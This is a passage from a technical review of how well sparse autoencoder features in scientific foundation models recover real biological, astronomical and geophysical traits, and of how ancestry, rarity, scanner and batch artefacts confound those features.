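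Ding and Steinhardt studied the models' scores, not SAE features. But a model computes its scores from its activations, so the activations must also contain information related to species. An SAE could have features for that information.

*Beyond Nativeness*, a study of viral proteins in the ESM models, provides more direct evidence about activations. It found one dominant direction that runs from cellular proteins, which the models predict well, through viral proteins to shuffled and random sequences. A feature along this direction might seem to mark viruses when it marks sequences that the model predicts poorly. A linear classifier could still identify viral proteins after the study accounted for how well the model predicted them, so the activations contain some information specific to viruses.

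Arcadia Science found a similar pattern in Evo 2, which assigns higher probabilities to human genes that are evolutionarily older. Arcadia suggests this is because older genes have more relatives in the training data. Older genes also tend to perform basic functions and change slowly, which would make them easier to predict even from balanced data. The correlation comes from averages over windows of 250 million years, so it probably overstates how well age predicts any one gene's probability.

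### Controls for ancestry and species

The most common control is a homology-aware split, which keeps related proteins from appearing in both the training and test sets. *RumiFold* reports a lead over GO-GPT v2, an earlier function predictor, that disappears when related proteins are excluded. On a benchmark of Gene Ontology terms, RumiFold scored 0.683 and GO-GPT v2 scored 0.666. On test proteins with less than 50% identity to any training protein, the scores fell to 0.508 and 0.511.

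Splitting the labelled data does not remove proteins that the foundation model saw during its own training. Arcadia describes a test in which ESM-2 predicted heat stability better with an ordinary clustered split than when researchers kept the test proteins out of ESM-2's original training data. For SAE features, a more useful check is to recalculate F1 with one protein per family, as in the zinc example. The nucleophilic elbow feature in Biohub's atlas would probably do well on this check, because it was active in enzymes with many different folds.

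Tests within one protein family remove differences between families. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* studies only nanobodies, so no feature could predict stability merely by recognising nanobodies. However, it fits the SAE to a model already trained on melting temperatures, so the features were not learned independently of the labels. Experiments that mutate one protein many times are another good source of data, but a feature may simply mark conserved positions, which a conservation score could also do.

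Researchers can similarly hold species constant, as the Evo 2 team did by comparing prophages with bacterial DNA from the same genomes. Their search therefore could not have selected a feature for a bacterial species.

A predictor given only the organism's species and wider groups, such as genus and phylum, would measure the effect of species directly. If it predicted melting temperature as well as the SAE features did, the features' accuracy would not be evidence that they capture what makes proteins stable. A stricter test would give the predictor both species and protein family, then check whether adding the features improved its predictions. This comparison takes almost no compute, but studies of protein SAEs rarely include it.

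Balancing the SAE's training data is more difficult. Adams and colleagues used UniRef50, which already removes many near-duplicates, and still found many family-specific features. Arcadia thinned 219 protein families by sequence similarity and found that some barely changed while others shrank rapidly, so one similarity threshold does not balance all families. Strict filters also discard rare organisms. Keeping only species with at least two proteins in the database would remove about 48% of species. More varied data can help. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* found that mixed-species training improved the recovery of human annotations. But changing the SAE's data cannot remove a bias that the foundation model has already learned.

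### Ancestry as a subject of research

Supporters of SAEs can reply that ancestry is itself biological information. A feature that tracks a protein family is a reasonable basis for guessing what an unknown protein does, as sequence search is, because related proteins often have similar functions.

Features that track ancestry could also help evolutionary biologists. Biohub hopes its atlas will reveal distant relatives, but these features could have another use. If a feature typical of one bacterial group were active on a single gene in a distant group, the gene might have moved between them.

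This reply is good if the claim is about ancestry. The feature in the zinc example recovers a protein family perfectly and would be useful for finding new members. But for evolutionary questions, the SAE has to compete with sequence alignment and tree-building programs, which biologists have refined for decades. Lupo and colleagues could count the differences between aligned proteins directly, and Goodfire's team already had the bacterial tree, so neither study uncovered an unknown relationship.

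The distinction matters most when someone uses a feature to change a protein. Strengthening the zinc feature might help add a binding site to an unrelated protein, while strengthening the family feature would more likely make the protein resemble that family, whether or not it bound zinc.

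## Whether known traits are found when labels are withheld: animals, galaxies and satellite images

Features are easier to check in images than in proteins, partly because nobody has a complete list of what proteins do. Anyone can see whether a feature is active on the dorsal fin of a fish, and people have already outlined the body parts of thousands of animals. Beattie and colleagues use such outlines in a test they call controlled rediscovery, in which they train an SAE without labels and then check whether its features match concepts that people had labelled.

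If an SAE fails to find known traits when labels are withheld, there is little reason to trust it to find unknown ones. Success is weaker evidence, because known traits are not a random sample of all traits. Naturalists tended to name the conspicuous ones first. Suppose an SAE finds 80% of conspicuous traits and 10% of subtle ones. If 90% of known traits but only 10% of unknown traits are conspicuous, it will find 73% of the known traits and 17% of the unknown ones.

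It also matters how thoroughly the researchers withheld the labels. They can use labels to train the foundation model, to train the SAE, or to choose the settings and features to report. The SAEs in the studies below were trained without labels, but most of the studies used labels at one of the other stages.

### Everyday objects

Beattie and colleagues began with ADE20K, a set of photographs labelled with 150 classes of object, such as "person" and "toilet". They trained SAEs on DINOv3's activations for a different set of photographs. For each class, they used part of ADE20K to choose the single SAE feature that best predicted the class, then scored that feature on the rest.

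Their main score is average precision, the area under the precision–recall curve when all image patches are ranked by a feature's strength. A perfect feature scores 1, and a random one scores about the class's share of all patches. The table also gives purity, the share of a feature's 16 strongest patches that have the same label, and coverage, the share of classes for which at least one feature has an average precision of 0.3 or more.

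| Method | Active entries per patch | Mean average precision | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 1 | 0.031 | 0.795 | 0.026 |
| PCA | 256 | 0.093 | 0.612 | 0.079 |
| Matryoshka TopK SAE | 64 | 0.389 | 0.788 | 0.576 |

In the revised paper, a plain SAE had a mean average precision of 0.224, compared with 0.088 for SemiNMF. The first version, from November 2025, reported 0.313 for the plain SAE, so its score seems to depend a good deal on the details of the experiment. Both SAE scores are still well above those of the older methods.

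The scoring penalizes k-means for splitting a class across clusters, however. Beattie and colleagues used 16,384 clusters, to match the size of the SAE's dictionary, and matched each class to only one cluster. If people fill 5% of all patches and are spread evenly over 50 clusters that contain nothing else, each cluster holds 2% of the "person" patches. Its average precision is then 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.05, or about 0.07, even though the cluster is perfectly pure. The purity scores suggest that a person browsing the clusters would find them about as coherent as the SAE's features. The SAE is much better at capturing a whole class in one feature, so the researcher doesn't have to notice that many clusters belong together. Running k-means with a few hundred clusters would show how much of this advantage remains.

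The choice of foundation model mattered as much as the choice of method. An SAE on Perception Encoder, which learned by matching images to captions, had a mean average precision of only 0.110. The layer mattered too, and in the first version of the paper, coverage was 0.450 at the last of DINOv3's 24 layers and 0.152 at layer 16. Beattie and colleagues could compare layers this way because they had labels. Reconstruction error would have been a misleading guide, since the later layers were harder to reconstruct but gave better features. A researcher looking for unknown traits has no labels for them, and would have to hope that the best layer for known traits is also the best for new ones.

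### Fish parts and butterfly wings

The team also trained an SAE on 56,300 images of fish and tested it on 4,600 others from FishVista, a collection in which experts outlined ten body parts. Seven of the ten had a feature with an average precision of at least 0.3, and the mean was 0.543. The SAE recovered parts that fill many patches, such as the head, far more reliably than rare ones. The team compared SAEs with the older methods on ADE20K but not on the fish, so it is unclear whether PCA or k-means would have the same weakness.

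The butterfly study is closer to what a biologist would actually do. *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* are separate species whose local forms have evolved to look almost identical, and specialists tell them apart by small differences in wing pattern. Beattie and colleagues trained SAEs on 24,800 images of *Heliconius* and took three pairs of mimics. To find the features that best separated each pair, they ranked them by a score called selectivity:

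selectivity = |U/(n₁n₂) − 0.5| × 2

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images of each butterfly. Each image's value is the feature's highest strength anywhere in it. U, from the Mann–Whitney test, is the number of pairs, one image from each group, in which the first group's image has the higher value. Ten images of each butterfly give 100 pairs. If the first group's image has the higher value in 90 of them, U is 90 and selectivity is |0.9 − 0.5| × 2 = 0.8. Selectivity is near 0 if the feature cannot separate the groups (a U of about 50 in this example) and 1 if it is always stronger in one group, whichever group that is.

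Small groups would make this score unreliable. With ten images of each butterfly, an irrelevant feature has about a 0.15% chance of scoring 0.8 or more, so a dictionary of 16,384 irrelevant features would contain about 25 that scored this high. As a check, a team member who specialises in *Heliconius* wing patterns examined whether the five highest-ranked features for each pair made biological sense.

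| Mimic pair (*erato* / *melpomene*) | Top features that match a known diagnostic trait | Trait |
|---|---|---|
| *cyrbia* / *cythera* | 3 of 5 | Fringe of the hindwing |
| *lativitta* / *malleti* | 5 of 5 | Black bar or stripes on the hindwing |
| *notabilis* / *plesseni* | 4 of 5 | Position of the red forewing patch |

In each pair, 60% to 100% of the top features matched a known trait, including the top-ranked one. But the 12 matching features represent only three traits, one per pair. The lists pool features from several SAEs trained on the same images, so the same trait could easily appear several times. The specialist also knew which traits to expect, and the team does not report how often lower-ranked features would have passed the same inspection.

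Two of the remaining features, for *cyrbia* and *cythera*, may represent the shape of the red forewing patch, which is also a known trait, but their activity was too diffuse to tell. The last one marks a white patch on the upper forewing of *notabilis*. The team notes that no diagnostic trait for that part of the wing is well documented in this pair, but it does not claim to have found one. Measuring the patch in museum specimens not given to the SAE would show whether it distinguishes the two butterflies. The search also turned up an *erato* mislabelled as *melpomene* in the collection.

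Selectivity uses the subspecies labels, so this search was supervised. The same labels could be used to train a classifier to separate the two butterflies, and attribution could then show which parts of the wing it relied on. Beattie and colleagues did not try this, but it would be the most informative baseline, because it starts from the same information and might well highlight the hindwing fringe. The SAE could still have an advantage if a pair differs in several ways, since a classifier can reach high accuracy from one obvious difference and ignore the others. The top-five lists do not show such an advantage, because one trait dominates the list for each pair.

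Beattie and colleagues present their work as validating an instrument, "not as delivering novel biological or physical discoveries themselves". Recovered traits can still be useful, because experts have measured the traits of only a small share of the millions of specimens in collections. *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images* (2026) uses SAE features to mark parts of specimens and then has a multimodal language model describe those parts.

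### Galaxies

Galaxy Zoo gives astronomers a large set of labels to test against. Its volunteers classify galaxies by answering a branching series of questions, such as whether a galaxy is smooth or has a disk. In *Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology*, Wu and Walmsley (2025) trained Matryoshka SAEs on two models of images from the Euclid space telescope. The first model, Zoobot, had learned to predict the volunteers' answers, so only the SAE was trained without labels. The second was self-supervised and had learned to fill in hidden parts of three million images, a task Wu and Walmsley say it does better than professional astronomers.

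They calculated each SAE feature's rank correlation with every Galaxy Zoo label and kept the largest, ignoring the sign. They did the same for principal components. The table averages these correlations over the components that account for the most variance and over the SAE features that are active most often.

| Model | Entries | PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoobot | Top 5 | 0.618 | 0.402 |
| Zoobot | Top 64 | 0.176 | 0.296 |
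| Self-supervised | Top 5 | 0.455 | 0.589 |
| Self-supervised | Top 64 | 0.434 | 0.523 |

In Zoobot, the first PCA component separates smooth galaxies from those with disks or other features, with a correlation of about 0.87. Later components quickly become hard to interpret, while the SAE's features stay moderately aligned with known traits. An astronomer who wanted only the few most important differences between galaxies would do better with PCA.

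The averages do not show how many different labels each method recovers; that would require a coverage score like the one for ADE20K. Dozens of SAE features can closely track the same label, but only a few principal components can, because they are uncorrelated with one another. Wu and Walmsley's random baseline is also easy to beat. It is the correlation expected from features unrelated to the images, which they put at 0.041 for Zoobot. (Their formula gives about 0.06 with natural logarithms, which does not change the conclusion.) Random directions in Zoobot's own activations would be much harder to beat, because Zoobot learned to predict these very labels.

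The self-supervised model's higher correlations were mostly with labels that volunteers use to report a faulty image. Its features were active mainly on image artefacts such as saturated stars and ghost reflections. Representing large, bright artefacts should help a model that has to reconstruct every pixel. These features could help astronomers clean up a survey, but they reveal little about galaxies.

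Some Zoobot features represent traits that the Galaxy Zoo questions don't cover, including dust lanes in edge-on disk galaxies and elliptical galaxies with bluer companions. Astronomers have long known about dust lanes, so these are recoveries, but they show that an SAE can find concepts missing from the labels used to train the model, which the ADE20K and fish tests could not show. To look for more, Wu and Walmsley tried to predict each feature from all the volunteers' answers together. A feature that they cannot predict this way may be new, but they point out that it may also be a mixture of unrelated things.

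An alternative is to make the model itself sparse. Wu (2025), in *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks*, trained an image network to predict a galaxy's metallicity, the abundance of oxygen relative to hydrogen in its gas. Just before the output, the network keeps only the four strongest of its 512 features and adds them with fixed weights. Metallicity in the sample varied by 0.207 dex (1 dex is a factor of ten). Using two features, the network's typical error was 0.087 dex, or about 22%, compared with 0.085 dex for an ordinary network and 0.175 dex for a regression on the first two principal components of an ordinary network.

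One of the two features is strongest in red galaxies with bright cores, which have high metallicity, and the other in blue disks seen edge-on, which have low metallicity. Their accuracy is not surprising, because the network had only one number to predict and could compute most of the answer inside the features. The images that activate them are more informative, but Wu warns that the edge-on feature reflects a known bias. The survey measured metallicity through optical fibres, which pick up more light from a disk's metal-poor outskirts when the disk is edge-on. The sparse network therefore recovered an effect of the measurement along with properties of the galaxies, as the classifier for Alzheimer's disease may have done with blood samples.

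Sparse networks and SAEs suit different tasks. Wu's method needs an outcome to predict and returns only features that help predict it, so there are few of them and they are easy to inspect. An SAE on a general model covers many more concepts, but most are irrelevant to any one question.

When astronomers already know what they are looking for, a simpler method than a sparse autoencoder may be enough. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied AION-1, which takes in images together with a map of where the survey's software detected objects. Shifting the map by 25 pixels while leaving the image unchanged cut the model's estimate of a galaxy's brightness by 79%. Kendiukhov then tried to correct the estimate by adding a direction to the model's activations. Directions from 13 of 15 sparse dictionaries worked less well than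 the difference between the average activations with the correct map and with the shifted one.

### Land cover and wildfires

Earth embeddings are vectors that summarise a year of satellite observations for each ten-metre square of land. Google's AlphaEarth provides 64 numbers per square, and a similar dataset, Tessera, provides 128. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) trained SAEs with 1,024 features on both datasets and compared the features with existing maps. They sorted the maps' classes into 20 groups, such as water and cropland.

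A feature counted as aligned with a group if its AUROC for one of the group's classes was at least 0.65, or at most 0.35 for a feature that marks a class by being inactive. AlphaEarth's original 64 dimensions were aligned with a median of 12 groups each, while 88% of the Matryoshka SAE's features were aligned with at most one, including 80% that were aligned with none. The team also trained an SAE whose decoder stayed fixed at random directions, so it could not learn a dictionary.

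| Result on AlphaEarth | Trained SAE | SAE with a random dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Features aligned with at most one group | 88% | 89% |
| Features aligned with at least one group | 136 | 234 |
| Map classes with a matching feature (AUROC of at least 0.60) | 140 | 129 |
| Variance left unexplained | 2.7% | 22% |

Sparsity explains the first row, because a feature that is active only within one class, on a fraction f of its pixels, has an AUROC of 0.5 + f/2. It therefore needs to cover 30% of the class to reach 0.65. With 16 of 1,024 features active at each pixel, the average feature is active on only 1.6% of pixels, so most features are too narrow to match one broad class, let alone several, whether or not the dictionary has learned anything. The trained dictionary reconstructs the embeddings far better and covers map classes slightly better. The best original dimensions detect a given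 group better than the best SAE features do, with a mean AUROC of 0.84 against 0.75.

Benson and colleagues also looked for subtypes that broad land-cover maps leave out. They picked three features that were active mainly on woody vegetation and examined the 2,000 places where each was strongest. For one feature, 80% of these places had a tropical rainforest climate, and for another, 91% had subarctic or continental climates. These matches do not establish that the features represent forest types, because climate changes gradually across the globe and any compact region will have a fairly uniform climate. When the team divided forests into random compact regions of the same size, the regions agreed with the climate and vegetation maps about as well as the features did. The features may represent parts of the world instead of kinds of forest, and the team concludes that the method is not yet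 reliable enough for practical use.

Wildfires allow a better test because their location and date are known. *Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface* (2026) looks for features that are more active on burned than on unburned land. The researchers selected a small family of features on one tile of California's 2021 Dixie Fire, then applied it unchanged to three other Californian fires. In each case, the difference in activity between burned and unburned land peaked in the first year after the fire. They then tested the method on 3,940 mapped events on six continents. Choosing features on one fire and checking them on others guards against chance matches, and the timing makes it unlikely that the features only mark a type of forest that tends to burn.

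The fire features recover a known trait, and researchers selected them using an existing satellite measure of burn severity. They could have seen many of the same burn scars without an SAE. According to *Annual Earth-observation embeddings encode wildfire disturbance and support simplified burned area mapping* (2026), fire is a dominant pattern in Tessera's embeddings for the year of the fire, and PCA and k-means separate burned from unburned land. The separation was much weaker in AlphaEarth, where agreement between k-means clusters and burned areas rose only from 0.65 to 0.68. An SAE would be most useful in cases like AlphaEarth, where the signal is present but other variation hides it from simpler methods.

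### Cyclones in a weather model

GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained an SAE with 4,096 features on its middle layer and compared the features with hand-labelled maps of extreme weather. The best feature for tropical cyclones had an F1 score of 0.48, while the best of the layer's 512 neurons had 0.01. They did not report a probe on all 512 neurons together, which would show how well cyclones can be detected without the SAE.

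Two other features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice through the year, although GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers it, but stress that they have shown only a correlation. The features could instead be following polar temperature, which has a similar yearly cycle and is among the model's inputs. An SAE trained on a copy of GraphCast with random weights also had features with daily and yearly cycles, so a matching cycle is weak evidence that the model infers sea ice. A better test would be whether the features still follow the ice in years when the ice was unusually extensive for the temperature.

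The cyclone feature passed a stricter check than most features in biology have faced. MacMillan and Ouellette strengthened or weakened it while GraphCast forecast Hurricane Ida over ten days. The storm strengthened or weakened with it and, except at the largest increase, kept roughly the same path and died out over land. To test whether the altered forecasts obeyed the laws of physics, they calculated the wind from the pressure, since the pressure difference around a hurricane's eye must balance the forces on the rotating air. For moderate changes to the feature, the calculated winds still agreed with the forecast winds. The feature therefore controls something close to a whole storm, not just one variable, although MacMillan and Ouellette note that GraphCast's later layers may have corrected an unphysical change.

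In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019, years outside GraphCast's training data. Each of five separately trained SAEs had a feature that matched cyclones, though the best feature's median F1 score varied from 0.345 to 0.512. In GraphCast's deeper layers, the best feature matched where the cyclone would be six hours later more closely than where it was at the time, as expected of a forecasting model.

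These studies recovered only things that meteorologists had already defined precisely. The results may not carry over to every physical model. According to Kendiukhov, *Sparse probes and murky physics* (2026), which studied a foundation model for fluids and similar systems, found features that were only partly consistent and matched no standard set of physical quantities.

### Rare traits

The poor recovery of rare fish parts matters more for discovery than any of the average scores. A trait that nobody has described is more likely to be rare than common, because somebody would probably have noticed a common one. One reason Wu and Walmsley give for using SAEs is that classification schemes made by hand may miss galaxies too unusual for people to come across. If SAEs also favour common concepts, they will be worst at finding the rare traits that researchers most need them to find.

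Average precision depends on how common a part is, which explains some of the difference in scores between common and rare parts. Suppose a feature is active on 80% of the patches that show a certain part and on 1% of all other patches. If the part appears in a tenth of all patches, the feature's precision is 0.90. If it appears in one patch in a thousand, precision falls to 0.07, although the feature distinguishes the part from everything else equally well. A low score for a rare part therefore does not prove that the SAE failed to learn it, but a biologist using the feature in the second case would still have to reject about 12 false examples for every true one.

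The training loss also favors common traits over rare ones. An entry that reduces the reconstruction error by 0.5 on one patch in 10,000 lowers the average loss by 0.00005. An entry that reduces it by 0.01 on one patch in ten lowers the average by 0.001, 20 times as much. Training therefore tends to use a spare entry to split a common concept more finely before using one to represent a rare concept. Rare concepts are the easiest to store in superposition, so the foundation model may represent a rare trait well even though the SAE has no entry for it.

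Rarity alone does not determine whether an SAE finds a trait. Cyclones occupied only about one in 10,000 of the mesh points that MacMillan and Ouellette examined, yet the SAE had a good feature for them. Cyclones are intense, and GraphCast must represent them to forecast the weather around them, so they probably change its activations a great deal. A faint marking on the wings of a few butterflies is neither prominent nor something a vision model must represent to do its task.

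Beattie and colleagues suggest that rare traits may need more data, targeted sampling or new training methods. Targeted sampling is difficult when the target is unknown, but researchers could train a second SAE on the patches that the first one reconstructs worst. They could also measure how rare a trait can be before the method misses it. In the fish collection, for example, they could remove most of the images that show a common part, retrain the SAE, and keep removing more and retraining until no feature for the part remains. A biologist who found nothing new in a collection would then know roughly which traits the search could have missed.

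## Whether features in microscopy, pathology and medical imaging show biology or artefacts

Beattie and colleagues could check what a fish feature responded to by looking at the fish. This is harder with a tissue slide, because the image also contains traces of how a laboratory made it, such as stain strength, scanner colours and folds in the tissue. If most images of a disease come from one hospital, these traces can predict the disease even though they are unrelated to it, as sample handling may have done in the Alzheimer's blood study.

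An SAE's training loss does not distinguish biology from artefacts, and it favours common patterns over rare ones. A new scanner can change every patch of a slide, while a rare cell changes only a few. Supporters hope that SAEs will represent technical variation in separate features, as one did with the saturated stars in galaxy images, so that researchers can recognise and delete those features. Sceptics expect many features to mix biology with technical variation, so that even a feature with a convincing biological name would respond partly to the scanner.

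### Microscopy and control cells

*Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning* (Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues, 2024) studied two foundation models trained to fill in hidden parts of microscope images of dyed cells, many of which had a gene switched off. Laboratories run such experiments in batches, and small differences in conditions cause batch effects, which alter every image in a batch. A linear probe on the larger model's activations predicted which of 272 batches an image came from with 88% accuracy, but predicted which of 39 groups of related genes was switched off with only 32% accuracy.

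To keep ordinary variation from dominating the dictionary, the team used images of untreated cells as controls. They rescaled every activation x before training:

x′ = W(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation of the control cells, and the matrix W comes from a PCA of the controls. After this step, called whitening, the controls vary equally in all directions. Suppose they originally have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.5 along another, and switching off a gene shifts the activations by 2 along both. After whitening, the shifts are 0.2 and 4. The gene's effect stands out in the direction where the controls originally varied little, which makes the dictionary more likely to represent it.

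Whitening reduces anything that varies among the controls, so it doesn't require a list of artefacts. This includes variation from the stages of cell division and, if the controls come from many batches, differences between batches. But if a gene's real effect is to change how cells divide, whitening will shrink that effect too. It can also magnify noise in directions where the controls barely differ.

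The team then replaced the usual encoder with a search called Iterative Codebook Feature Learning (ICFL). For each activation, the search works as follows:

1. Find the five dictionary entries that best match the activation.
2. Calculate the strengths at which these five reconstruct it most accurately.
3. Subtract that reconstruction and repeat the search on the remainder, for 20 rounds in all.

This gives at most 100 active features. Gradient descent then adjusts the dictionary to reduce the remaining error. Every 100 training steps, the method also replaces one entry in each nearly identical pair with a random direction.

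Subtraction helps the search find faint patterns. Suppose the activation is (5, 1) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), which score 5, 4.6 and 1. A TopK encoder using these scores with k = 2 would keep the first two entries, although they largely duplicate each other. A search that picks one entry at a time would take (1, 0), subtract 5 × (1, 0), and be left with (0, 1), which matches the third entry exactly.

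With whitening, 341 of ICFL's 8,192 features were dead, compared with 8,026 for a TopK SAE. The TopK SAE therefore had only 166 working features, which made it a weak baseline compared with Gao and colleagues' TopK SAEs. ICFL reconstructed the activations better and its features were more selective, but probes on the two methods' reconstructions were about equally accurate. Probe accuracy clearly fell without whitening, so whitening with control images seems to have mattered more than the new algorithm for preserving biological information.

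The table shows how well probes on the original activations performed and how many ICFL features were selective for each kind of label. A feature's selectivity for a label is the percentage of images with that label that activate it, minus the percentage of other images that do.

| What the label identifies | Number of labels | Probe accuracy | Features with selectivity above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
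| Cell type | 23 | 97.2% | 455 |
| Experimental batch | 272 | 87.8% | 77 |
| Gene silenced with siRNA | 1,138 | 51.6% | 141 |
| Gene knocked out with CRISPR | 5 | 94.6% | 2 |
| Group of related genes | 39 | 32.1% | 37 |

At a stricter threshold, 73 features were selective for a cell type and 11 for a batch, but none for a gene or gene group. The reconstructions also kept nearly all the information about batches but lost some about gene groups. Whitening therefore strengthened the biological signal relative to the artefacts but did not remove the artefacts. For every task except batch prediction, the team trained and tested the probes on different experiments, so a probe could not score well just by detecting the batch.

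They also compared ICFL with CellProfiler, a standard program that computes expert-designed measurements such as cell size and shape. The best ICFL features were almost as selective for silenced genes as the best of 964 CellProfiler measurements, and the two methods tended to do well on the same genes. This is a good result for a method that uses no labels, but a biologist could have found much the same thing with CellProfiler.

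One ICFL feature responded to the loss of genes that hold neighbouring cells together. In five images, an expert judged that 31 of 124 cells had escaped the treatment, and the feature's heatmap was dark on 27 of them. The heatmap was brightest in rings around the affected cells, which had shrunk. Several other directions the team examined were also strongest where there were no cells. Empty space can appear because the treatment harmed the cells or because fewer cells went into the well. Control wells on the same plate would help to tell which.

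### Cell types in tissue slides

Pathologists diagnose cancer and other diseases from thin slices of stained tissue. Le, Shen and colleagues (2024) at PathAI, a pathology software company, trained an SAE with 3,072 features on a pathology model called PLUTO (*Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders*). They then tested whether single features correlated with the number of cells of a given type in patches from 1,932 slides of breast, lung and prostate cancer.

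The best SAE feature for plasma cells, which make antibodies, had a correlation of 0.70 with the number of these cells. The best of PLUTO's 384 original dimensions had a correlation of 0.29 and also tracked other cell types. The best features for other cells had correlations of 0.63 (lymphocytes), 0.38 (macrophages), 0.37 (cancer cells) and 0.21 (fibroblasts). The plasma-cell feature therefore explains 49% of the variation in plasma-cell counts, while the fibroblast feature explains only 4% of the variation in fibroblast counts. An SAE on a similar model trained on everyday photographs had much weaker correlations, so the result depends on what PLUTO learned from tissue.

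The counts came from another PathAI model, which identifies cells in the same images. If a dark stain made both models mistake other cells for plasma cells, the correlation would go up. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) avoids this problem by identifying cells from gene activity measured in the same tissue.

Le and colleagues checked for artefacts in several ways. The plasma-cell feature also worked on melanomas and on head and neck cancers, which came from a different collection. In PLUTO's last layer, the best features for the five cell types were about as strong on slides from one scanner model as on slides from all others. This is encouraging, but the team had picked these five features because they followed cell counts, so the result is only weak evidence about the other 3,067.

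Many of the other features depend on the stain. About 47% of all features responded specifically to slides on which antibodies colour a chosen protein, and 12% to slides with the standard pink and purple stain. Only 8% had both kinds of slide among the 100 patches that activated them most strongly. Other features marked blur, tissue folds and ink. When the team grouped similar features, one group contained features for macrophages full of carbon, leftover brown stain and marker ink, presumably because all three look dark. The company's follow-up, *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model*, again finds features for cell types but concludes that SAEs do not yet separate concepts completely.

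### Scanners and tissue folds

Scanning the same tissue twice is a better test, because any difference between the images must then be technical. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) did this in *EXPOSE* with 8,141 prostate cancer samples. They trained an SAE with 3,840 features on images from both scanners, then trained a linear classifier to tell the scanners apart. They set to zero the features with the largest weights for the second scanner and used the rest to predict whether the cancer would return within five years.

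The relapse classifier was trained only on the first scanner's images. The team tested it on samples from new patients, using images from both scanners, and on four other sets of images that differed in how staff had prepared or digitised the tissue.

| Input to the relapse classifier | Mean AUROC, two familiar scanners | Mean AUROC, four unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.684 | 0.614 |
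| All SAE features | 0.693 | 0.609 |
| SAE features without 256 scanner features | 0.696 | 0.610 |
| SAE features without 3,500 scanner features | 0.692 | 0.622 |

The original classifier's score fell by 0.07 on images with unfamiliar preparation, and the best SAE version recovered less than 0.01 of that. On one of the four sets, every SAE version did worse than the original activations. The best result on unfamiliar images required removing 91% of the features, so the gain is hard to attribute to removing a few artefacts. Removing 3,500 features at random would show how much of the gain comes from giving the classifier fewer inputs, but the relapse results do not include that control.

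The features with the most weight for relapse mostly differed from those with the most weight for the scanner, so the SAE separated the two to some extent. But the scanner features were often active on the same tissue in both scans. Apparently, a feature can respond to a real tissue structure but activate more or less strongly depending on the scanner. Deleting such a feature also removes biological information.

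Deleting features works better when the artefact is easy to see. Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, trained an SAE on more than 120 million patches from 32 types of cancer and found five features for tissue folds. They then trained a tumour detector on data in which folds occurred with normal tissue. The detector found 99% of tumours in data with the same bias, but only 61% in data in which folds occurred with tumours instead. Setting the fold features to zero raised the 61% to 95% without retraining.

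The team had planted this artefact, so they knew what to look for. They report only the share of tumours found, so it is unclear whether the change also increased false alarms. A classifier trained to recognise folds could also have removed the affected patches. The SAE's advantage is again its breadth, since it might also have features for artefacts nobody has thought of.

### Age and scanner in brain MRI

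In Alzheimer's research, age is a bigger problem than folds or stains, because healthy brains also shrink with age. Nerrise, Yin and colleagues (2026) address this in *GeoSAE*, which applies SAEs to BrainIAC, a foundation model for brain MRI. They used 13,218 scans of 1,974 people from ADNI, a large Alzheimer's study, and 1,266 scans of 690 people from AIBL, an Australian study.

An ordinary TopK SAE had only 23 live features. Adding a penalty that encourages scans with similar BrainIAC activations to have similar feature scores raised the number to 161. The penalty applies before the TopK step, so it also trains features whose scores are not among the largest.

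They labelled each feature by its correlation with diagnosis, sex, a genetic risk factor (APOE4) and other illnesses, after adjusting for age. For diagnosis, the adjusted correlation is

ρ = (r_fd − r_fa · r_da) / (√(1 − r_fa²) · √(1 − r_da²))

where r_fd is the correlation between feature and diagnosis, r_fa between feature and age, and r_da between diagnosis and age. Suppose two features both have a correlation of 0.30 with diagnosis, and diagnosis has a correlation of 0.50 with age. If the first feature's correlation with age is 0.60, its adjusted correlation is zero, so age accounts for the whole association. If the second feature's correlation with age is 0.10, its adjusted correlation is 0.29. Without the adjustment, the team would have labelled no feature as related to Alzheimer's, because every feature followed age more closely than diagnosis.

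The main test used the 16 most frequently active features to predict which of 926 people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease.

| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Age, sex and APOE4 | 0.643 |
| All 768 BrainIAC activations | 0.687 |
| Supervised network trained on the scans | 0.729 |
| 16 principal components | 0.734 |
| 16 features from an ordinary TopK SAE | 0.737 |
| 16 dimensions from a β-VAE, an older unsupervised network | 0.740 |
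| 16 GeoSAE features | 0.746 |

GeoSAE has the highest AUROC, but it beats PCA by only 0.012. With 343 people who developed the disease and 583 who did not, an AUROC of 0.746 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.71 to 0.78. Comparing methods on the same people is more precise than this interval implies, but the reported ± figures are only 0.002 to 0.004 for most methods, so they probably reflect variation between repeated runs and not which people were sampled. The large gain over BrainIAC's full activations seems to come mainly from using fewer inputs, since PCA achieves most of it.

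The team adjusted for age but not for the scanner. Between 11 and 29 features in each layer were associated with the scanner's manufacturer, mostly in the last three layers. The team used layer 9, which comes just before these three and gave the most accurate prediction of Alzheimer's. Twenty-six of the 161 features were associated with memantine, an Alzheimer's drug. Nerrise and colleagues suggest that drugs for the disease affect brain structure, but doctors prescribe memantine mainly to people with more advanced disease, which could explain the association on its own.

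In AIBL, the Australian study, the features had similar age-adjusted correlations with diagnosis to those in ADNI (r = 0.89 between the two studies). This is good evidence that the associations are not specific to ADNI. The team could not repeat the prediction test because only 11 people in AIBL had later developed Alzheimer's.

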